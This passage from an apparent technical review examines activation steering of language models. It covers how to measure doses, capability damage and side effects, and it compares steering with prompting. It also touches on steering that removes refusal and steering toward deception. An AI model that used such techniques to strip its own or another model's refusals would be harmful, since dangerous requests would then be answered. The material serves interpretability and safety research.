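A coefficient of 1 adds the vector once, but vectors differ in length, so comparing coefficients can be misleading. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared several refusal vectors by the lowest dose at which each prompt's outcome flipped. In one model, the coefficient that flipped the median harmful prompt ranged from 0.82 to 2.46 across vectors. Most of that spread came from the vectors' lengths, which ranged from 2.8 to 5.9. The doses were nearly the same when measured as distances in activation space.

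Raj dealt with this by rescaling all seven vectors at a layer to their average length, *m*. That makes coefficients comparable within a layer, but not between layers or models, because the activations themselves differ in size. According to *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), they differ by orders of magnitude across models and grow with depth. A push of a given length matters less when it is added to larger activations. Raj therefore also reports the dose as a fraction of *r*, the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer:

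$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,m}{r}$$

If η is 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as a typical activation vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) varies this slightly by making the push a fixed fraction of the length of each token's own activation vector.

Readers can badly misread a strength of 1 if a paper doesn't name the unit. In the vision-language model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered, the activations at the chosen layers had lengths of about 244 to 391, and the steering vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. Adding the vector once, at a strength of 1, is therefore a relative dose of roughly 0.14. A reader who took 1 to mean the full length of the activations would steer about seven times as strongly and probably get gibberish.

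Two pushes with the same relative dose are equal in size but can still have different effects, as Yu and colleagues showed by comparing the two versions of Mistral 7B.

### The capability budget

To measure capability damage, Raj used three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a described event). The steered and unsteered models answered the same questions, about 1,500 per test.

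A measured loss of half a point on 1,500 questions might reflect a true loss of one and a half points, or none. To allow for this, Raj bootstrapped a confidence interval by redrawing the questions at random with repeats 10,000 times and recalculating the change in accuracy each time. A coefficient is within a one-point budget only if the lower end of this interval is at or above −1 on all three tests. A measured change of −0.5 points with an interval from −1.6 to +0.6 therefore counts as a loss of 1.6 points and exceeds the budget. Raj chose the coefficient within budget that had the largest gain in the target behaviour, or zero (no steering) if none of them improved it.

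Drug regulators use the same rule when a company wants to show that a treatment is not much worse than another. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie above a margin set in advance, for safety as well as efficacy. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the treatment. If a loss counted only when it was statistically significant, a developer could meet any budget by testing on very few questions.

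### Freezing the operating point

The best of several noisy measurements usually overestimates a setting's true performance slightly, because the setting was chosen partly for its luck. Raj therefore fixed each operating point (the layer and coefficient) and tested it on held-out questions, without choosing another if it failed. An operating point survived if the lower bound on its behavioural gain was above zero and the lower bounds on all three capability tests were within budget.

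| Budget | No steering chosen | Steering chosen | Survived the held-out test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 32 of 56 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 1 of 56 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 0 of 56 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Across the 109 distinct operating points, the average behavioural gain was 12.5 points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on the new ones. At the one-point budget, 23 of the 24 effects persisted on the new questions, but only 9 of the 24 operating points stayed within the capability limit.

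Survival requires only an effect greater than zero. Like Taimeskhanov and colleagues' rule, Raj's procedure returns the largest effect within the limit, even if that effect is too small to be useful. For example, an average shift of 12 points would be of little use to a developer who wants a chatbot to refuse 95% of harmful requests.

Some of the zeros may also result from the coarse grid. The smallest non-zero coefficient was 0.5, so a coefficient of 0.2 might have passed in some of the 32 cases. If damage grows as the theory predicts, small doses are the most likely to fit a tight budget, and a finer grid near zero would add little work. A curve may also have a sharp peak at one coefficient that doesn't reappear on new data, so *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) chooses an operating point from a stable stretch of the curve over an isolated peak when the two score about the same.

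### Noise at the strict budget

Raj warns that the low survival rate at one point may come from wide confidence intervals as well as real damage.

Suppose steering turns as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, so it does no net damage. If a share *f* of the answers on an *n*-question test flips between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is √(*f*/*n*), or 0.58 points when 5% of answers flip on 1,500 questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 1.13 points, below the measured change. Even if the measured loss were zero, the interval would extend past a one-point budget and the intervention would fail.

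The table gives the chance that a harmless intervention passes all three of Raj's held-out tests (1,500, 1,172 and 1,500 questions), assuming the three results are independent.

| Answers that flip | 1-point budget | 3-point budget | 5-point budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 41% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 6% | 99% | over 99% |
| 14% | 0.5% | 60% | 99% |

With a tolerance of one percentage point, Raj's survival rate of 37.5% is close to the figure for harmless interventions that flip 2% of answers, so it is compatible with no real damage but doesn't rule damage out. Noise is a weaker explanation for the failures with a tolerance of three percentage points, at which 44 of 55 operating points passed the capability tests. Most of those 11 failures probably reflect a real loss of accuracy, unless steering flipped a great many answers.

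The last row of the table uses a flip rate from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), which compiles 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions that take up less memory. The share of answers that flipped was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. Accuracy didn't change in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. On MMLU, the typical flip rate was 14%. At that rate, a test needs 8,656 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally accurate models are within one point of each other, 2,164 for two points, and 962 for three. A weak steering push may flip far fewer answers than compression does, but at a 14% flip rate Raj's 1,500 questions are too few to certify that a loss is within one point.

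Comparing the two models question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends, greatly reduces the standard error. If Raj had treated the steered and unsteered runs as separate samples, the standard error for a model with 50% accuracy would have been 1.8 points, about three times the 0.58 in the example above. When a model picks its words at random, some flips happen by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers to each question can make the estimate more precise without adding questions.

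### Matched controls

A drug trial compares the drug with a placebo because patients may improve for reasons unrelated to the drug. Steering needs a similar check, since any large push on a model's activations may change its answers. Raj tested each of the 109 operating points against 20 substitute vectors of each of three kinds:

- Equal norm: a random direction with the same length as the real vector. This tests whether the size of the push is enough to explain the effect.
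- Shuffled labels: a vector built from the same pairs of answers, but with a coin toss deciding which answer in each pair counts as showing the behaviour. This tests whether the texts and the averaging procedure would produce the effect without the right labels.
- Equal off-target KL divergence: a random direction scaled until it disrupts the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. This tests whether general disruption is enough.

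Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For next-token probabilities *p* before steering and *q* after it, KL divergence is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all tokens, and it is zero only if nothing has changed. If steering moves a choice between two tokens from 50–50 to 60–40, the divergence is about 0.020. If it moves the choice to 70–30, the divergence is 0.087, roughly four times as much for twice the shift. Raj measured KL divergence on 48 prompts about the six other behaviours, and matched the real vector's figure to within 10% in about 95% of attempts.

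| Control | Average gain, real vector | Average gain, control | Real vector beats nearly all controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal norm | 12.4 points | 0.1 points | 96% of operating points |
| Shuffled labels | 12.4 points | 0.1 points | 72% |
| Equal off-target KL | 12.4 points | 0.3 points | 84% |

The last column gives the share of operating points where the real vector's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls. Twenty is a small sample for estimating a percentile, and Raj treats these shares as descriptive.

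Equal norm is the weakest of these comparisons. An activation vector has thousands of dimensions, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular one, so a random push may barely affect the output. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give the reason in a formula. For small coefficients *c*, the off-target KL divergence is approximately

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,v^\top F v$$

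where *F*, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. Two vectors of the same length can have very different values of *v*ᵀ*Fv*, and so can disrupt the model to very different degrees. Fixing κ removes that difference and leaves only the question of whether the vector points toward the behaviour.

Luo and colleagues' own results are less reassuring than Raj's. They steered Qwen3 14B away from sycophancy and compared the CAA vector with 320 random directions at equal off-target KL. The random directions had 26.5% of the CAA vector's effect on average, so about a quarter of the apparent efficacy in that experiment came from disruption unrelated to sycophancy. The experiment covered only one behaviour at one layer of one model. But Raj's near-zero average could also hide some such disruption, because it pools cases that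 push a behaviour up with cases that push it down. If general disruption always moved the answers in the same direction, it would count as a gain in half of the cases and a loss in the other half.

The shuffled-label control has a different weakness. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of the shuffled vectors still pointed largely the same way as the real one, with a cosine above 0.5. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) About as many pointed largely the opposite way. These two groups push the behaviour strongly in opposite directions, and their average effect is near zero only because they cancel out. This probably explains why Raj's shuffled controls had almost no average effect but were still the hardest to beat. It also makes shuffled vectors a poor placebo, since many of them contain a large component of the real vector.

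Even a vector that passes all three comparisons may do something other than what its name suggests. Luo and colleagues tested their anti-sycophancy vectors on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They used two models and two scoring methods. In all four combinations, steering made the model better at correcting users who were wrong, but in three it also made the model worse when the user was right, as if it had become more likely to contradict users in general. A researcher who tested only the prompts with mistaken users would have counted that tendency as efficacy.

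### Damage outside the protected tests

Raj's budget covered only three tests, so damage also had to be checked on others. At the operating points chosen for the three-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the budget. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.63%. This perplexity measures how well the steered model predicts human-written text, so repetitive output can't lower it as it did in Jeong's experiments.

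The perplexity result is better supported than the GSM8K result. Raj scored 32,768 tokens per model, and the damage rose consistently with the relative dose, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The GSM8K test used only 64 problems, so each problem changes the score by 1.6 points, and the confidence interval excluded zero in only 14 of the 56 cases. The average across cases is more reliable than any single case, but all 56 used the same 64 problems, so an unlucky choice of problems would affect them all.

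Such a small test can't show that an intervention is safe, either. *RidgeFill* (2026), a paper on speeding up language models, notes that when a model makes no new mistakes on *n* items, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. With 138 items, this upper bound is 2.15 points, so even a result with no new mistakes couldn't show that the damage is within a two-point budget. With 64 items, the bound is about 4.6 points.

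A likely reason for the large drop is that the protected tests require a single choice, whereas a maths problem requires many correct steps in a row. A push that rarely changes a single choice is more likely to cause an error somewhere in a long calculation. Whatever the cause, adding GSM8K to the protected tests would have lowered the window's upper edge, and perhaps left no window in some cases.

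The European Medicines Agency's guideline describes the same danger in drug trials. A trial that can't detect differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely. For a language model, a capability test can be insensitive because it is too easy, too short or badly scored. When Singh rescored the same outputs with a different rule for extracting the final answer, the model's measured accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

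### From multiple choice to free-form answers

Efficacy can also fail to carry over from one question format to another. Raj chose every operating point on two-option questions, but chatbots mostly write free text. For three behaviours, Raj therefore had each model answer 24 open-ended prompts with negative steering, no steering and positive steering. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the behaviour from 0 to 4 without being told which answers came from a steered model.

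| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering toward refusal didn't increase refusal, and steering away from hallucination slightly increased it.

These averages leave out some of the worst outcomes. In 12 of the 288 sets of three answers, at least one answer hit the 4,096-token limit before finishing, and Raj excluded those sets before scoring. All 12 came from Llama 3.1. Seven of them occurred under steering away from refusal, which is 29% of the prompts in that condition. Failing to finish an answer is a serious form of off-target damage that a multiple-choice test can't detect.

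The format of a multiple-choice question may explain part of the gap. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared CAA vectors with random ones under several ways of coding the answer options. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original coding and zero when the coding was reversed. A vector can evidently encode how the answers in its training pairs were labelled as well as what they meant. Raj scores answers by their meaning, not their letter, which reduces this problem at the scoring stage.

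The free-form scores are also uncertain, because Raj didn't check the judge against human ratings. Luo and colleagues did check a different judge, Gemma, and it scored 0.56 on a measure of agreement, below the 0.80 they had required.

### The index depends on the unit

A therapeutic index is one dose divided by another, so multiplying every dose by the same number doesn't change it. If a vector has an ED50 of α = 1 and a TD50 of α = 3, its index is 3 whether the doses are expressed as α or as the relative dose η.

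Off-target KL divergence is another reasonable unit of dose, since it measures how much an intervention disturbs the model. But for small doses it grows with the square of the coefficient α, so tripling α multiplies the divergence by nine. A vector with an index of 3 when dose is measured by α therefore has an index of 9 when dose is measured by KL divergence, even though its effects are the same.

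Changing the unit changes the slopes as well as the index. A Hill curve with a slope of 4 in α has a slope of 2 in KL divergence, because α⁴ is the square of α². Suppose the intervention must work on 95% of prompts and may harm at most 10%, and both curves have a slope of 4 in α. A window then requires an index of at least 3.6 in α, or 13.1 in KL divergence. The vector's index is 3 in α and 9 in KL divergence, so it falls short in both units. The choice of unit therefore doesn't affect which settings fall inside a window.

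In this example no dose meets both standards, even though the index is 9, above the cutoffs of 2 or 3 that pharmacologists use for a "narrow" index. Those cutoffs therefore can't be applied to language models. An index for an AI intervention means little without its unit, and reporting the two doses is more useful.

The square law is also only an approximation. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that the true divergence can be larger or smaller than the quadratic formula gives once the dose is no longer small. KL divergence on unrelated prompts is itself a kind of damage, so a graph with it on the horizontal axis plots effect against damage and no longer shows the dose. Luo and colleagues therefore write that matching KL divergence "fixes an operating point rather than a dose". *FishBack* (2026) explicitly uses KL divergence as a measure of damage, and leaves out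 the tokens that express the target concept so that the intended effect isn't counted as damage.

### Why one combined score is not enough

Many steering papers avoid the two curves by combining effect and quality into one number. The usual choice comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark that covers 500 concepts. A language model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept (*C*), how well it addresses the instruction (*I*) and how fluent it is (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

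$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero. This prevents a method from earning a high score with fluent text that ignores the concept, or with gibberish full of concept words. But very different replies get the same score:

| Reply | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good answer, concept absent | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
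| Good answer, concept mentioned briefly | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Full of the concept, barely answers the question | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Full of the concept, unreadable | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A score of zero can mean that the dose was too low to do anything or so high that it destroyed the text. In the experiments of Xenos and colleagues, three unsteered, undamaged models scored only 0.15 to 0.17 out of 2 on this measure because their answers rarely mentioned the concept. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), one steering method averaged 0.20 on the combined score and 0.78 on the concept score alone, with the best strength chosen separately for each. Its replies still scored 1.84 out of 2 for following instructions at a coefficient of 50, but both instruction-following and fluency collapsed at 200 and above. The combined score of 0.20 doesn't show where between 50 and 200 the damage became serious.

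Researchers often use the combined score to choose the operating point. Wu and colleagues picked the best-scoring strength for each concept on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, which guards against choosing a strength that scored well by chance. But one strength will always score best, even if none is both effective and tolerable. The formula also sets a fixed tradeoff between effect and damage, which may be very different from the one a developer of a safety intervention wants. In the table, a reply that barely answers the question ties with one that answers it well. The score also covers only some kinds of damage. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that some steering methods beat simple prompting on the combined score but lost that advantage once other side effects were plotted.

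The same ratings are much more informative when reported separately. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses the concept score to measure the effect, and the harmonic mean of instruction-following and fluency to measure capability damage. Wu and colleagues plotted concept scores against instruction scores and found that, for every method, instruction-following fell steadily as strength rose. The concept score kept rising with strength at later layers, but at earlier layers it rose and then fell, so beyond a certain strength more steering made both scores worse. For emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues don't average the ratings, but report the largest effect at which fluency and relevance both stay above 85 out of 100. This is Raj's budget rule with text quality in place of test accuracy.

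## What does steering damage as its strength rises?

Steering that is too strong can make a model's text incoherent, weaken a particular skill, or unintentionally change another behaviour. These kinds of damage can begin at different strengths, and a test for one may miss the others.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early study of this damage in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into a large number of directions called features, many of which match a recognisable concept. They steered along 29 features related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29, MMLU accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5, a range the researchers called the "sweet spot". It dropped sharply outside that range, in some cases until the model was unusable. This gives only a rough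 estimate of a window's upper edge, because the nine strengths were widely spaced.

Steering still changed other behaviour inside the sweet spot, and MMLU scores alone would not have revealed it. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased measures of gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration itself raised it by 3.9%.

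### Breakdown, skill loss and entangled shifts

In a general breakdown, the text becomes repetitive, ungrammatical or unrelated to the question. With skill loss, the model still writes well but gets worse at particular tasks, such as arithmetic or keeping to a word limit. In an entangled shift, the steering vector changes another behaviour, such as flattery or political opinion, along with its target.

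| Damage | Tests that detect it | Tests that can miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakdown | Ratings of fluency and relevance; perplexity, with a separate check for repetition | Multiple-choice tests scored from the probabilities of the options |
| Skill loss | A benchmark for that skill | Fluency ratings; benchmarks for other skills |
| Entangled shift | Tests of many other behaviours, such as bias, sycophancy and refusal | Fluency ratings; capability benchmarks |

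The damage a benchmark measures depends on its scoring method as well as its questions. If a researcher scores MMLU by comparing the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", the model doesn't have to write anything, so it may still score well even if it can no longer write coherently. If the model must first write out its reasoning, incoherent writing also lowers accuracy, so a lower score could reflect lost knowledge or lost fluency.

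### Eleven tests in one damage score

Yang and colleagues built a suite of tests called SteerScope to compare steering methods over their whole range of strengths. They tried 23 methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Nineteen change activations, two use prompts and two fine-tune the weights. They used nearly all of the methods to steer the models toward each of 500 concepts, and GPT-4o mini rated from 0 to 2 how clearly the replies expressed the concept. They ran most of the adjustable methods at 14 strengths.

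Of the suite's 15 metrics, one measures efficacy and eleven measure damage. The other three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data. The damage metrics are:

- ratings of the reply's fluency and of its relevance to the instruction
- MMLU, easy problems from the MATH benchmark, and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks
- IFEval, which checks instructions such as word limits
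- TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions
- two measures of social bias
- the share of harmful requests answered and the share of harmless requests declined.

Yang and colleagues average these into one composite:

$$D(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j(0)-x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$$

Here *x*ⱼ(α) is the score on test *j* at strength α, scored so that higher is better, and *s*ⱼ is the length of that test's scale. A composite of 0.10 means the eleven scores fell by an average of a tenth of their scales.

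The composite makes very different methods comparable, but it can understate damage because a gain on one test cancels a loss on another. A model that breaks down into gibberish can even score as safer, since gibberish contains no usable instructions for making a weapon. Multiple-choice tests also have a floor, which is the score from random guessing. A model that falls from 60% on MMLU to the 25% floor has lost everything the test can measure, but this adds only 0.35 ÷ 11, or about 0.03, to the composite.

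Equal weights are arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights under each of three schemes. They counted how often no other method, at any tested strength, had both a stronger effect and less damage than their main prompting method.

| How the weights were drawn | Prompting unbeaten, 2B | Prompting unbeaten, 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to equal | 100.0% | 100.0% |
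| Every combination equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Mostly on a few tests | 88.6% | 92.1% |

The comparison with prompting therefore hardly depends on how the tests are weighted, unless a developer cares about very few of them. But no weighting can account for damage that none of the eleven tests measures. The methods also ranked differently from test to test, especially in the 2B model. In both models, the ranking by wrongly declined requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other rankings, so a method that does well on capabilities may still cause over-refusal.

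### Prompting as the standard treatment

Random and shuffled vectors, like a placebo, show only whether an intervention works at all. When an effective treatment already exists, a trial may also compare a new drug with it to see whether the drug is better. For steering, the equivalent comparison is with prompting, because a developer can already change a model's behaviour by asking, without altering its activations. In a small test in its 2024 study, Anthropic found that prompting and feature steering had similar off-target effects.

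For each concept, SteerScope's main prompting method has another language model write a short instruction that goes before the user's request. None of the 19 activation methods beat this prompting method. In both models, every steering setting with a stronger effect than prompting also had more composite damage. One of the best methods was A-PSR, which uses such an instruction to train an intervention at every layer, with a strength that varies from token to token. At its selected strength, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, with composite damage of 0.11 and 0.12.

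Prompting isn't always the better choice. A-PSR produced stronger concept expression than the tailored prompts did. If a developer needs a stronger effect than a prompt can produce, prompting has no window, but steering might. Prompt strength also can't be adjusted continuously, although blunter wording can act as a higher dose. On 50 text concepts, Yang and colleagues also tested a fixed instruction to mention the concept even where it made no sense. In the 9B model, this instruction raised concept expression by 1.45 points, compared with 1.08 for the tailored prompts and 1.41 for A-PSR. It also lowered relevance by 0.51 points, compared with 0.04 for the tailored prompts and 0.20 for A-PSR.

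The concepts in SteerScope were mostly ordinary topics, and nobody was trying to stop the model from mentioning them. A hostile user can try to talk a model out of its instructions but can't delete a steering vector. SteerScope doesn't test whether the intended effect survives a hostile user's attempts to undo it, which may matter more for a safety intervention than a small difference in damage.

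*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) also compared steering with prompting, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that takes a description of a behaviour and chooses sparse-autoencoder features to produce it. The 14 behaviours included humour, empathy and being misleading. The models wrote out their reasoning on 171 MMLU questions, and GPT-4o mini rated behaviour and coherence on five-point scales.

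| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, no intervention | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 70B, no intervention | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer did serious damage, but this is weaker evidence for prompting because the table compares strong steering with a prompt that raised the 70B model's behaviour score by only 0.02 points. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, and a lower one might have matched the prompt's small effect with little damage. The comparison in SteerScope is fairer because prompting had a large effect there and the steering methods ran at many strengths.

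Much of the lost accuracy probably came from incoherent replies. Replies rated least coherent were right 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for those rated most coherent. Sprejer and colleagues also counted any reply without a properly marked answer as wrong. The damage varied with the behaviour. Steering the 8B model to be "educational" cut its accuracy to 24.7%, no better than guessing, while steering it to be concise left accuracy at 60.8%.

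How well steering works also depends on the behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours at coefficients from 1 to 20. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) and on misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It scored far lower than prompting at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which requires facts about the person as well as a speaking style. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. As the coefficient increased, the average trait score rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

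### Trained vectors and simple averages

DiffMean, SteerScope's name for the usual subtraction of average activations, had a much worse trade-off than A-PSR. The table shows each method at the strength with its best combined score, using English prompts on the 50 text concepts. "Loss" is the total drop in the relevance and fluency ratings, each out of 2.

| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Loss, 2B | Concept gain, 9B | Loss, 9B |
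| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| A-PSR, every layer | 1.31 | 0.55 | 1.41 | 0.30 |
| S-PSR, one layer | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.22 | 0.47 |
| DiffMean, one layer | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

In the 2B model, DiffMean lost about 1.7 points of relevance and fluency for each point of concept expression gained, compared with about 0.4 for A-PSR and 0.13 for prompting. Across SteerScope, methods that train their intervention generally did better than methods that compute a direction from activations or use a ready-made feature. Yang and colleagues suggest that training helps because it gives feedback on the task. Subtracting averages, as DiffMean does, doesn't include a check on how the resulting vector affects the model's replies.

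Training explains only part of A-PSR's advantage. In the 2B model, S-PSR, the single-layer version of A-PSR, lost about 1.2 points for each point it gained, three times as much as A-PSR lost. Spreading the intervention over many layers evidently accounts for much of A-PSR's advantage in that model.

The choice of layer may also have put DiffMean at a disadvantage in SteerScope. Every single-layer method acted at layer 20, to match the layer that several trained methods used. That layer is 77% of the way through the 2B model but 48% of the way through the 9B model. DiffMean's poor results therefore don't show how well the same kind of vector works at a well-chosen layer, whereas Raj searched for the best layer for each model and behaviour. DiffMean keeps a larger share of its effect than A-PSR does with few training examples.

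### Small doses and other languages

Some weak interventions in SteerScope improved scores they were not meant to affect. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction in the 2B model and measured MMLU again, the gains disappeared or turned into losses.

If damage grew only with the square of the dose, equal doses in opposite directions would cause the same damage, so part of this change must be proportional to the dose. A developer who needs to steer in the harmful direction will therefore see some damage even at the smallest doses, where a square law would give almost none.

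The language of the prompt also affects damage. Yang and colleagues kept each method at the strength selected in English and tried the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended effect usually changed little. But of the 28 combinations of method and model with a reasonably large effect in English, 25 lost more relevance in the other languages and 19 lost more fluency. For DiffMean in the 2B model, the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 points and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. An upper limit on strength measured in English may therefore be too high for users who write in Korean, and tests of the intended effect alone would not reveal this.

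### Shifts in other behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked specifically for entangled shifts. They used five steering methods to reduce hallucination, bias or refusal in three models, and measured the effects on other behaviours with 18 datasets. Their summary of the off-target changes is a root mean square:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{change on dataset } i)^2}$$

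If the score rises 10 points on one dataset and falls 10 on another, the result is 10, whereas in SteerScope's composite the two changes would cancel to zero. The drawback is that an improvement counts as much as a loss.

Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average. Social behaviours (such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations) and normative judgement (moral and political questions) changed by more than 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and by about 5% in the other two models. Steering against hallucination also shifted political answers, from 25% toward the right in one model to 28% toward the left in another.

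The small change in reasoning may understate the damage, because the main reasoning tests were multiple-choice, and that format missed most of the damage to written maths in Raj's experiments. Even so, the contrast shows that a capability budget can fail to detect large changes in other behaviour.

Limiting general disruption helps somewhat. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting whose KL divergence on everyday instructions exceeded 0.1. Without this filter, entangled shifts often more than doubled. But the 10% shifts in Llama occurred even with the filter.

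Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, mapped these shifts in much more detail. They took 67 behaviours, such as empathy, thoroughness and detecting harmful intent, and found vectors that reliably changed about 50 of them in each of three models. For each vector, they first found the widest range of doses that raised the output's perplexity by no more than 20% and didn't make the text too repetitive. The largest acceptable dose was 0.8–6% of the length of a typical activation vector in Gemma 3 4B, depending on the behaviour, and 30–80% in Qwen2.5 7B.

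Ong and colleagues then steered at five doses within each range, generating about 128,000 replies per model. Another model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant shift was 0.20–0.25 points over the whole range of doses, and the largest exceeded one point. In a small control test, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual dose, so the shifts depend on what the vector represents as well as on steering strength.

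About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern. Vectors that made the model show more initiative also made it give more examples and explanation, and vectors that made it terse did the opposite. Some side effects may therefore be easy to guess, but about half of the significant ones stayed largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed the pattern.

The shifts were close to proportional to the dose. A straight line fit detectably poorly in 12–23% of cases, compared with 5% expected by chance, but adding a curve improved the fit only slightly. Entangled shifts are therefore harder to avoid than damage that grows with the square of the dose, because lowering the dose reduces the intended effect by about the same proportion as the side effect.

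Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity between steering vectors is a poor guide to side effects, so a developer can't reliably avoid them by choosing a vector that points in a different direction from the vectors for sensitive behaviours. Even the best variant of the measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that the side effect between two behaviours can change sign depending on which one is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't predict both results. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs like this.

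Their own forecast uses only text from the unsteered model. They fit one linear map that predicts how a change at the steered layer will appear a few layers later, and a separate probe that recognises each behaviour there. Together, they predict whether steering will increase or decrease the behaviour. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

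The improvement over existing methods is less clear. Plain cosine similarity got the direction right in 66–75% of its own largest predictions, and in a matched comparison the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The scores also depend heavily on the judging model. One of the researchers rated replies for 15 of the behaviours, and the judging model's scores met the researchers' standard for agreement with those ratings on only four.

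The forecast's top tenth contained only 18–23% of the side effects that turned out to be in the largest tenth. The forecast can suggest which behaviours to test first, but a developer who tested only that top tenth would miss about four in five of the largest shifts.

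## What does strengthening or removing refusal cost?

When a developer can test for only a few side effects, the choice of tests can determine whether a change to refusal appears to have a therapeutic window. The most obvious damage from strengthening refusal is over-refusal, which a knowledge test like MMLU doesn't measure. Removing refusal makes the model answer dangerous requests, but that is often the intended effect, so researchers have to look for damage elsewhere.

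### Refusal against over-refusal

Models refuse requests for many reasons besides danger. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built a separate refusal direction for each of eleven categories of request. Seven concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover requests that a model can't sensibly fulfil because they treat it as a person, ask for something it can't do, omit necessary information or have no determinable answer.

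The eleven directions differ geometrically. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions built from different prompts in the same category had an average cosine above 0.95, so the differences among the eleven aren't just sampling noise.

Joad and colleagues added each direction to Gemma at four coefficients. Every direction had length 1, so a given coefficient always added a vector of the same length. They counted refusals on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table shows their results averaged within the two groups.

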